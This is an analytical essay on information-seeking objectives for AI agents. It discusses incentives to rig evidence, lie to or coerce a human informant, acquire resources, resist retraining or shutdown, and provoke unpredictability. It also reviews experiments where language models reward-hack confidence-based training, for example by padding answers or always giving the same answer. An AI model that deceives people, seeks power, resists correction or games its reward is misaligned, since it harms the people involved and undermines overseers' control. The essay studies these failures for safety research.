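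In the diagram of the laboratory, a chain of arrows runs from the system's choice of experiment, including how to set up the assay, to the assay's condition, then to the reading, then to the posterior, and then to the objective. Another arrow runs from the true theory to the reading, but none runs from the system's choice to the theory.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X makes a difference to its utility. In symbols, the condition is

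E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations assume that the agent acts optimally and take account of what it has observed. U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. The inequality has to hold for every optimal way of acting. Suppose the system's best decision is to have the poor assay recalibrated and then run it, for an expected gain of 0.531 bits. If it still ran the test but the assay was in the condition it would have had without recalibration, the expected gain would be 0.029. The two differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the condition of the assay. It would have no such incentive on the temperature of the room if the robot arm merely happened to warm it, because side effects do not count.

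Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram allows this incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The assay's condition, the reading and the posterior all lie on such a chain, but the true theory does not. The diagram and the label-swapping argument therefore lead to the same conclusion, that the system has no reason to try to make A true. If the target were a goat's position, an arrow would run from the system's choice to that position, and the system might have an incentive to control it.

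The diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, or whether a particular system has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Everitt and colleagues therefore write in their 2019 paper that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one. Recalibrating the assay and rigging it both act on the same chain of arrows, so we need the arithmetic to tell them apart.

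*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes two reasons an agent might benefit from controlling a variable. It describes a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The system would benefit from upgrading the tracker's software, but only because a more accurate step count would improve its recommendation. The paper calls this an incentive for information. The system also has an incentive for direct control, because it would benefit if the person exercised more, and exercise improves fitness whatever the tracker shows.

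In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues give a rule for recognising an incentive for information. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else. A forecaster rewarded by the log score fits this description, because the assay reading affects its score only through the report it then files. If the forecaster rigged the assay, it would know that the reading was worthless and would still report even odds, so it would gain nothing.

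Unlike a forecaster choosing what to report, an information seeker with a fixed updating rule makes no further choice after it gets a reading. The reading changes the posterior, and the posterior determines the objective. If the updating rule is exact, this difference doesn't matter, because the exact posterior is also the forecaster's best report. If the rule ignores the rigging, the system can score well on its objective using readings it knows are worthless.

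Entropy and the log score are therefore no longer equivalent here. The information seeker is more dangerous than the forecaster because the forecaster can correct for a rigged reading when it chooses its report.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues treat rewards based on beliefs as a possible way to stop an agent from faking its observations. In their example, a robot earns a point for each diamond it sees in a goal area and loses one for each rock. The robot can cover its camera lens with small pictures of diamonds, which then appear wherever it looks. A robot rewarded for what its camera shows will cover the lens and go to the goal area. A robot rewarded for its beliefs about where the diamonds are gains nothing from the pictures, provided it remembers putting them there.

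Hibbard suggested that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from that model, not directly from its observations. He compared this to watching a film, where a viewer learns what happens in the story without believing it happened in the real world. He demonstrated the approach with two simple examples and acknowledged that it would not work in every environment.

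Everitt and colleagues argue that the solution works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might record 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another lists the states in the opposite order and records it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would misinterpret the second model's beliefs and encourage the opposite behaviour. An entropy objective avoids this mistake, because entropy is the same whichever state comes first, but it can still fail if the model is more confident than the evidence warrants. The solution also requires that observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task, since the agent's beliefs cannot contain information that its history does not.

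An agent with a reward of this kind may also have reasons to protect or alter the model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that whether it does depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that a different model may guide its future actions, it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present one. An information seeker that gained reward from a faulty updating rule could then have a reason to stop engineers from correcting the rule.

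If the agent instead plans as though it will always use its present model, it has no instrumental goal to influence future models. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If such an agent considered overwriting the probability of A with 0.99, it would judge the edit by its present model, which still gives A even odds, and so would count a gain of 0 bits instead of 0.919.

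In both cases, Everitt and colleagues use the same predictive model to plan the agent's actions and to produce the beliefs that determine its reward. Their result therefore rules out corruption of a good updating rule, but a planner that knows more than the rule could leave it unchanged and still collect 0.985 bits by rigging the assay.

### Better evidence from unwilling people

People can be sources of evidence too. Suppose the laboratory's system asks a technician whether an earlier experiment favoured A or B. She made a mistake in that experiment and is afraid to discuss it, so her answer points to the true theory only six times in ten. If the system falsely promises her that nobody will find out what she says, she answers more freely, and that rises to nine times in ten. The lie raises the expected information gain from 0.029 to 0.531 bits, the same increase that recalibrating the poor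 assay produced.

A system that learns more about its target by falsely promising a technician confidentiality is not tampering with its evidence. Exact Bayesian reasoning would not prevent the deception, because the evidence really does improve. An honest promise might work equally well, but under this objective, the system would have reason to prefer it only if it expected to need the technician's trust again.

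Coercion can raise the objective even when it makes some answers less reliable. Suppose the technician believes the system wants A to be true. Under threat, she says "A" nine times in ten when A is true, but also half the time when B is true. Her answer now provides 0.147 bits of information, about five times as much as her reluctant answer did. A system that models her fear correctly will give less weight to an answer of "A" and still prefer to threaten her. It would gain nothing by forcing her to say "A" regardless of what she knew, because her answer would then carry no information, like the result of an assay jammed on positive.

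*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gives a milder example of the same incentive, a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. In his 2014 book, Hibbard expects capable agents to seek out information that others want to keep secret, add cameras and other sensors, and mislead and manipulate people whenever this increases their utility. He says knowledge-seeking agents are susceptible to these behaviours, even though they may resist the delusion box. A designer could choose a utility function that penalises spying and lying, but entropy doesn't penalise them because it measures only the remaining uncertainty.

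The system may also seek information about the informant herself. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system recommending posts might predict a user's clicks more easily when she is more emotional, and so might show her posts that provoke strong emotions. If the laboratory's system sought to learn what the technician would decide tomorrow, it could question her more closely today. It could also frighten her into a particular decision, which would make its belief about that decision both confident and true.

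## Whether an information seeker would want resources and survival

So far the laboratory's system has used the instruments its designers supplied. A system that plans further ahead could also try to get more instruments. Suppose every assay machine has a 20 per cent chance of being permanently stuck on one reading, independently of the others. However often the system runs a single machine, it has a 20 per cent chance of learning nothing about which theory is true, so it can expect to gain at most 0.8 bits. Two machines have only a 4 per cent chance of both being stuck, so a second machine raises the limit to 0.96 bits, and a third raises it to 0.992.

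The same reasoning applies to electricity, computing power and time, since a system cannot make a second run if somebody switches it off after the first. Researchers call this an instrumental reason, because the system wants resources for what they help it achieve. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a similar incentive for systems that learn from reward, which can benefit from gaining "power" so that they can intervene in how they receive their reward. An information seeker that updates its beliefs exactly gains nothing by faking its evidence, but it still benefits from power over whatever the evidence depends on.

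Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known example. He imagined a machine that tries to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Computation helps answer a mathematical question as assays help answer a laboratory one. In the version in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine turns the whole solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

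The hypothesis is no longer open. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Finding it took much less than a planet's worth of computers, so Minsky's example is now only an illustration.

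### A limit on what there is to learn

There is a good reply to the instrumental argument. Each test's expected gain is a fall in entropy, and the entropy left after one test is the starting point for the next. When we add up the gains from n tests of a fixed target θ, everything therefore cancels except the first and last terms:

Total expected gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y₁, …, yₙ)] ≤ H(θ)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. With two equally likely theories, the limit is 1 bit, however many machines the system owns and however long it runs them. The table shows how quickly the system approaches that limit when it has a good assay and knows the assay is working.

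| Runs of the good assay | Total expected gain | Most that further resources could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 3 | 0.862 bits | 0.138 bits |
| 5 | 0.957 bits | 0.043 bits |
| 10 | 0.997 bits | 0.003 bits |

After ten runs, a second laboratory, or even a thousand laboratories, could add at most 0.003 bits on average. On this argument, an information seeker with a simple question would want only modest resources.

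### Doubt that never reaches zero

The limit restricts how much the system can gain, but not how much it will do to gain it. A system that simply maximises its objective prefers 0.003 bits to nothing, so it will make another run if the run is free. Because the assay makes errors, no finite number of runs removes all doubt. A fourth machine would likewise raise the limit from 0.992 to 0.9984 bits, and each further machine would add a fifth as much as the one before.

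Minsky's machine could go on in the same way after finding a proof. The program that checked the proof might contain a bug, so the machine would have reason to write a second checker, then a third, and then to build new hardware in case the old was faulty. The mathematicians who checked Alpöge's proof also used more than one program. People eventually stop because they have other uses for their time, but a machine with no other aim would keep checking.

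This objection shows that a bounded objective can lead to unbounded effort, but only if nothing counts against making more effort. Almost any competing consideration would outweigh a preference for 0.003 bits over nothing, so a designer may be able to restore the limit by adding one.

### Targets that are very large or refill

The bound is less reassuring when the target is the system's whole environment. An environment with a million independent yes-or-no facts, each at even odds, contains a million bits of information. With infinitely many possible worlds, the number of bits can be infinite, even though the probabilities sum to one. Suppose 4 worlds equally share a probability of 1/2, another 16 share 1/4, another 256 share 1/8, and so on. Finding the true world within these groups takes 2, 4 and 8 bits. Weighted by its probability, each group adds 1 bit, so the total over infinitely many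 groups is infinite.

Something similar happens with the priors in the theory of universal agents, which are meant to cover every world a computer could simulate. A universal probability gives an object a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves that the Shannon entropy of such a distribution is infinite. A knowledge-seeking agent with this kind of prior therefore has no finite limit on how much it can hope to learn.

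Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid this by changing the exponent to −K(1 + ε), where ε is any number above zero. This makes complex worlds slightly less probable and the entropy finite. Their agent, Inq, seeks reward but explores more often when it expects to learn more. They use the finite entropy to prove that its probability of exploring eventually falls to zero. Whether an agent stops exploring can therefore depend on a small change to the prior.

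If the target includes things the system can change, the system can create more to learn. Suppose the target is which way up the coins in a room are at each moment, and the system earns a reward for every bit it gains. After it has looked at the coins, it has nothing left to learn, but it can toss one and look again to gain 1 bit. With a thousand coins, it can gain a thousand bits per round for as long as it keeps running. The bound does not apply, because it assumes that θ stays the same. This system has a lasting reason to acquire coins, cameras and robot arms, and to stop anyone from turning it off.

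A system rewarded at each moment for low entropy would instead look at the coins once and then leave them alone or glue them down, just as it would fence in the goat. Fixing the target would also help if the question were whether a particular coin is fair, since the tosses then matter only for what they reveal about the coin. But a fixed target can still reward tossing coins if every hypothesis is a deterministic world, because each hypothesis then specifies the result of every future toss. Learning which world is true includes learning all those results, so a million future tosses add a million bits to a target that is technically fixed.

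### Planning ahead and paying for tests

A system that chooses only its next experiment has much less use for resources. Suppose that only the poor assay works today, but the system could spend the day repairing the good one. Running the poor assay has an expected gain of 0.029 bits and the repair has none, so a system that looks one step ahead runs the poor assay. A system that plans for two days makes the repair, because repairing the good assay and then running it has an expected gain of 0.531 bits, compared with 0.057 for running the poor assay twice. With a horizon of years, the same calculation could favour building a power station first.

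A short horizon helps only if each step is small. If the list of available experiments includes "repair the good assay and run it" as a single item, the one-step system will choose that item. Whoever writes the list therefore decides how much the system can do in one step.

A designer can also penalise tests. Suppose each run of the good assay deducts 0.1 bits from the system's score. A run yields an expected 0.531 bits when the two theories are equally likely and 0.211 bits when one is a reading ahead, so the system runs the assay in both cases. Once either theory is two readings ahead, the system stops, because only 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain and no further testing could gain enough to offset the penalty for even one run. It makes 2.4 runs on average.

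When the available information is bounded, the charge also bounds the number of runs. A plan is worth carrying out only if its total gain is at least its total charge, so the expected number of runs cannot exceed the initial entropy divided by the charge per run. That limit is 10 runs for the two theories and 10 million for an environment with a million bits, which would be enough for a large research programme. The coins have no limit, because each toss gains 1 bit and the charge is 0.1 bits.

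The designer also has to penalize the right things. If the system is penalized for running assays but not for asking the technician, it has reason to question her all day. If it is penalized for electricity recorded on the laboratory's meter, it has reason to find a socket that bypasses the meter. These are ordinary problems in reward design, and an information objective does not solve them.

### Traps

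The information-gain agent that Orseau et al. defined in 2013 avoids inescapable traps because they would cut off its future evidence. The definition works for any prior over a countable class of random worlds, meaning one whose members can be numbered. But the agent acts on its own beliefs, so it cannot avoid a trap that those beliefs give it no reason to suspect.

An information seeker should be more cautious the more it has left to learn. Suppose it sees a room and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the door will lock behind it for good, leaving it with nothing new to observe. Going in would show whether the door locks, which is worth 0.081 bits. If the system expects to learn another 100 bits elsewhere, going in loses 1 bit on average, so it stays out. If it expects only 5 more bits, the average loss is 0.05 bits, and going in is better than never finding out. A patient system would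 do better still by learning the 5 bits first and trying the door last.

This differs from the survival instinct people tend to imagine in a machine. The system protects its future only for the evidence it might gain, and would give up that future for one last piece of information once there was nothing else left to learn. The difference may not matter to an engineer who wants to switch it off before then.

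### Agents whose code can be altered

Ring and Orseau studied survival directly in the second half of their 2011 paper. They let the environment read and rewrite an agent's code, and added a survival agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. This agent can stop exploring. If it believes strongly enough that an action will cause the environment to delete its program for one step, it will never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

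They then compared the survival agent with the agents that had access to a delusion box. In a simplified case, a reward seeker behaves exactly like the survival agent. The box already gives it the maximum reward at every step, so it can only lose the code that makes it use the box. The knowledge seeker "cannot be reduced to a survival agent", because keeping its code intact does not by itself give it new knowledge. It has to make observations, some of which may be risky.

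Ring and Orseau's argument depends on strong assumptions. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the agents' code, and the agents being compared already know how their environment works. Their argument about the knowledge seeker is based on a simpler agent that earns 1 whenever it wrongly predicts the next observation. They assume that once this agent's code is altered, it would see only predictable observations. Under that assumption, the agent needs intact code to be surprised, but intact code does not guarantee surprise.

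The argument shows that the knowledge seeker wants more than survival, but it may still want survival a great deal. Ring and Orseau say that it must stop the environment from modifying it to keep choosing intelligently. An engineer who comes to retrain the system is part of that environment. The entropy bound roughly measures how much the system would lose. The laboratory's system could lose up to 1 bit if she came before the first test, and 0.095 bits if she came after two readings that agreed. The coin-tossing system would lose a thousand bits for every round it missed.

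### The danger of trying everything

Exploring can also destroy an agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about agents that learn from reward and are guaranteed, in any world that a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they find themselves. As the same researchers pointed out in 2019, even an agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns nothing afterwards meets this guarantee, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

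The proof starts with an agent that has tried some course of action a number of times and given it up. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but in that world one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every such world therefore has to try again. By the same reasoning, it must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising.

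Some of those courses of action may be dangerous. If one of them has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500. In the long run, the agent is certain to be destroyed or to lose access to every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world could find some way to destroy itself.

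The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose rewards approach the maximum and stay there. It also concerns reward learners that must do well in every computable world. A pure information seeker doesn't have to meet that requirement, and can decide that an experiment is too dangerous given its beliefs. A commenter in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that requiring good performance only in the environments a designer considers likely leads back to ordinary expected utility maximisation. An agent that maximises expected information under a prior is already an expected utility maximiser.

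Even so, the result bears on information seeking, because two of the three agents with the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues discuss, Inq and an earlier agent called BayesExp, explore by choosing whatever they expect to be most informative over a certain number of steps. All three agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Inq's explorations, called expeditions, can be as short as one step, and a one-step expedition gives no weight to what the agent might have learned later. On such an expedition, Inq would go through the door that might lock whenever that was the most informative next step, even if it could have learned 100 bits elsewhere later.

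Shortening the system's horizon therefore removes its reason to accumulate instruments and resist being switched off, but also its reason to be careful with itself and its surroundings. Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which hands over control to a mentor, possibly human, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. The mentor chooses the exploratory actions, so Mentee's safety depends on whether the mentor avoids dangerous experiments.

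### Whether curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has argued that an information seeker's interest in the world would make it safe for humans. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to build an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible. His reason was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people.

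Musk's argument has some merit, because people are a source of evidence that a system could not easily replace. If the system's target includes how human societies work, killing everyone would be a trap of the kind Orseau and his co-authors describe, because it would permanently cut off a large supply of observations. A system that sought only to settle the Riemann hypothesis would not have this reason to keep people alive. The argument therefore requires a broad target, which also gives the system the most reason to seek resources.

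But a capable system would compare people with whatever else it could make from the same land, energy and matter, rather than with asteroids. It might make particle accelerators, or artificial creatures designed to be more informative than humans. Musk's argument works only if people are among the best uses of those resources, and he gives no reason to think they are.

It also matters how many people the system would need. Suppose it is trying to learn what share of the population has a certain trait, and at first treats every share as equally likely. Testing one person yields 0.28 bits on average. Testing the first thousand yields about 4.4 bits, and the second thousand adds only about 0.5. For many questions about human beings, a few thousand people would provide most of the information. If the system's target included what each person was doing, it could have a use for all eight billion,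 but it would then have a reason to watch them all.

Even a system that kept everyone alive might treat them badly. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a curious AI might want to learn the effects of different methods of torture. The example is extreme, but as in the case of the frightened technician, the quickest way to find out what something does to people is often to do it to them. Human researchers accept slower methods because they have ethical rules, and an entropy objective contains none. Geneticists have kept fruit flies for more than a century because the flies are so informative, but their laboratories are not a model of good animal care.

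The post also argues that making an AI maximally curious is about as hard as giving it good values. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar objection. It cites a 2025 episode in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, had instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is evidence that developers cannot reliably give a model the exact aims they want. It is weak evidence about how a real information seeker would treat people, since Grok was a language model following instructions and did not choose actions based on what it would learn from them.

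Musk does not seem to regard a good outcome from AI as guaranteed. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly for humanity.

A system that earns a reward for each bit it learns about what people do next may also have reason to keep them unpredictable. A peaceful town where everyone follows a routine soon becomes easy to predict, which leaves the system little to learn. It can make people less predictable again by starting a rumour, cutting off the water or setting neighbours against each other, and then learn from watching what they do.

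## What happens when models are rewarded for their own beliefs

Most of the information seekers described so far exist only as mathematics. But since 2025, researchers have trained language models on rewards computed from the models' own probabilities, mainly because such rewards don't require a set of correct answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability before choosing one. To improve a model at mathematics, developers usually have it write several solutions to each problem. They then check the final answers against a reference and adjust the model to make the successful solutions more likely. This is a state reward, because it depends on whether the answer is right. The new experiments keep the procedure but reward the model for confidence instead of correctness.

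### Paying a model to be confident

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty. For a solution of n tokens, the formula is:

Self-certainty = (1/n) Σ D(U‖pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t, U gives every token the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a two-token vocabulary, a model at even odds scores 0, one at 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.737 bits, and one at 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.329 bits. Entropy can fall by at most 1 bit from even odds, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can always raise its score by becoming more confident.

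The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty while penalising large departures from the original model. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for a model trained on reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it rose from 67.3 to 79.2 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent. Training on self-certainty also raised the model's score on a programming test it had not trained for, from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training on reference answers did not improve that score.

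A model can therefore get better at mathematics without anyone telling it which answers are right. But most of the improvement came in the first ten updates. At that point the model scored 61.8 per cent on MATH500 and 81.1 per cent on GSM8K, slightly more than at the end of training.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on the same problems and compared self-certainty with two entropy rewards. The token-level entropy reward is the negative average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ). The trajectory-level entropy reward is the average log probability of the tokens the model wrote, (1/n) Σ log pₜ(yₜ). They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards push the model's entropy down. The table gives MATH500 accuracy, in per cent, for four of their runs.

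| Model and reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, token-level entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B improved for about 20 updates and then fell below its starting point. With the trajectory-level reward, its training broke down within the first 20 updates. The Instruct version, already trained to follow instructions, only got worse. The model specialised in mathematics kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its stronger knowledge of the subject.

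Much of Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came from learning to finish its solutions properly, since the test counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. Over the first 20 updates, the number of correct answers in a box rose from 260 to 288, while the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. The model's reasoning then deteriorated, and by 40 updates the number correct in any format had fallen to 261. (The paper's summary gives 235, but its breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

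One of Zhang and colleagues' test problems asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached its output limit. After 40 updates on token-level entropy, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 updates, it added up the terms wrongly, did not check, and answered −5x + 3. Zhang and colleagues connect this change to words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which appeared over a third less often in the same model's solutions during training on self-certainty. These words typically appear where a model's next-word prediction is uncertain, so rewarding confidence discourages both the words and the checking that goes with them.

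### Paying a model to agree with itself

Majority voting also removes the need for an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 32 times and gave each solution a reward of 1 if it reached the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This is a belief objective too, because the share of solutions that reach an answer estimates the model's probability for it. If the model's most likely answer has probability p, its average reward is about p.

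The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was tested on three sets of contest problems that it had not trained on. At its peak, accuracy with voting was roughly double the original model's. When the model trained on either of two training sets, voting did about as well as reference answers. On a third, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, voting reached 75 per cent of the accuracy that reference answers eventually produced. Accuracy in that run peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. By then, the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

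Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy under the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to every science problem after 846 updates on majority votes. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward, because the reward didn't take its working into account. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters.

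### How confidence feeds on itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why these rewards can help at first. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training on one round of votes ran to completion, the new probability would be:

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the current model. The formula is Bayes' rule for an observation that is k times as likely if the majority answer is right. With k = 9, the update is the same as for a positive reading from the good assay. A model that started at 0.6 would move to 0.931 after one round and 0.992 after two, although it had observed only its own opinion. In practice, each update makes only part of this move.

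If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that it holds even if the answer is wrong.

Suppose a model faces ten problems, each with one tempting wrong answer. On seven of them it gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and on the other three with probability 0.4. Its average accuracy is 54 per cent. Training on votes makes it certain of the answer it already gave most often to each problem, which raises accuracy to 70 per cent and leaves it certain of three wrong answers. The reward rises from 0.6 to 1 on all ten problems, so no one could tell from the reward which three answers are wrong.

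This mechanism explains the rise better than the fall. If every majority answer stayed the same, accuracy would level off at 70 per cent. The theorem assumes that a model keeps its original majority answers, but a model that answers 0 to everything has abandoned them. The explanation from Shafayat and colleagues fits the fall better. They suggest that on a large and difficult set of problems, it may be easier for a model to learn one answer for everything than to settle on an answer to each problem.

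He, Zuo and colleagues checked the first stage by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

They also trained the model on the DAPO problems with five different rewards. All of them eventually failed, in different ways.

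| Reward | What it pays for | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Sequence probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log probability per token | Repetitive text |

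Multiplying probabilities favours short answers, because each further token can only lower the product. Averaging removes that advantage, but the model can then improve its average by repeating an easily predicted phrase. With majority voting, even the most stable settings He, Zuo and colleagues found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates.

The model collapsed within 600 updates when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 128 or fewer. In one run with 32 training problems, the majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two other sets of contest problems improved. Confidence training can evidently improve a model's general habits even while it reinforces specific mistakes.

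### Whether the model can influence its judge

A fixed judge might seem safer than one that changes along with the model, but two experiments with fixed judges had opposite results.

Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model score the self-certainty of each new solution. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised its score, made its answers much longer and caused its accuracy to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had a model vote on every problem before its training began, and kept the winning answers as permanent labels. Training remained stable and produced about the same accuracy as updating the votes during training.

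The original model acted as judge in both experiments, but only Zhao's model could change what the judge read. The frozen copy judged a solution only by its text and did not correct for padding, much as the updating rule in the laboratory did not correct for a rigged assay. Adding a solved problem raised the objective without providing any more information about the answer to the original problem, which is tampering on a very small scale. In the second experiment, the votes had already been cast and the model could not affect them, so it faced an ordinary reward for giving the listed answer, even where the list was wrong.

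Zhao and colleagues found that letting the judge change along with the model prevented the padding, and concluded that this protects against exploitation. The protection is incomplete, because the models that Zhang and colleagues trained also scored themselves with their current probabilities, and several still became less accurate.

A model's judgement can be a better guide where checking is easy, as it is in simple arithmetic. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and used the model's judgements of whether its own expressions were correct as the reward. Those judgements became less accurate around update 200, as the model found ways to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising.

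### Paying a search agent for information

None of these models gathered outside evidence. In the earlier laboratory example, this would be like rewarding the laboratory for overwriting its probabilities without running an assay. Search agents are closer to real information seekers because they look up documents before answering.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, propose to score each search by how it changes the agent's beliefs about the answer. To estimate those beliefs, they sample 12 answers without the retrieved documents and 12 with them. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", and they add up the probabilities in each group. The realised information gain is the entropy over the groups without the documents minus the entropy with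 them.

As with the assays, a consistent Bayesian's expected gain from a search is never negative, but the realised gain depends on which documents the search returns. Hu and colleagues note that language models are imperfect Bayesians, so a misleading document can confuse the agent and make the realised gain negative. They consider this penalty useful because it trains the agent to avoid searches that confuse it.

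But a negative gain is not a reliable sign of a bad source. An honest assay produces one whenever its second reading contradicts its first. A misleading document can also have a positive gain, if it convinces the agent of something false. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, and for training they use a different reward:

r = log p(c* | with documents) − log p(c* | without documents)

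Here c* is the group of answers that matches the reference answer. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two answers and a document raises its confidence in one of them to 90 per cent.

| Effect of the document | Fall in entropy | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.848 bits |
| Probability of the correct answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.531 bits | −2.322 bits |

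The training reward is the improvement in the agent's log score. The agent also earns 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference, so its total reward is:

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + λ × (average r over its searches)

Both parts require the reference answer, so the reward is a state reward despite its name, though it depends on the agent's probabilities as well as the truth.

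An agent built on Qwen2.5-3B answered an average of 34.6 per cent of questions correctly across seven benchmarks when λ was 0.6, compared with 29.9 per cent when λ was 0 and only the final answer counted. Every positive weight that Hu and colleagues tried did better than zero, but the averages for 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 (32.7, 31.5, 30.4 and 32.0 per cent) follow no clear pattern, so part of the advantage at 0.6 may be luck. The agent's accuracy rose steadily throughout training. It learned more slowly at first than an agent rewarded only for its final answers, then overtook it.

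The reference answers may explain why there was no collapse, since they penalise confident errors. The comparison with the mathematics experiments can't confirm this, because the tasks differ and this agent received new evidence from its searches. The ablation changes only the weight λ, so it doesn't test what happens when the agent is rewarded for the fall in entropy alone.

### From a training reward to a goal

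The mathematics experiments are good evidence that training on a belief objective can raise confidence while accuracy falls, but much weaker evidence about a model's goals. Zhao's model may have padded its answers because training had reinforced a habit that happened to score well, without the model representing confidence as something to pursue.

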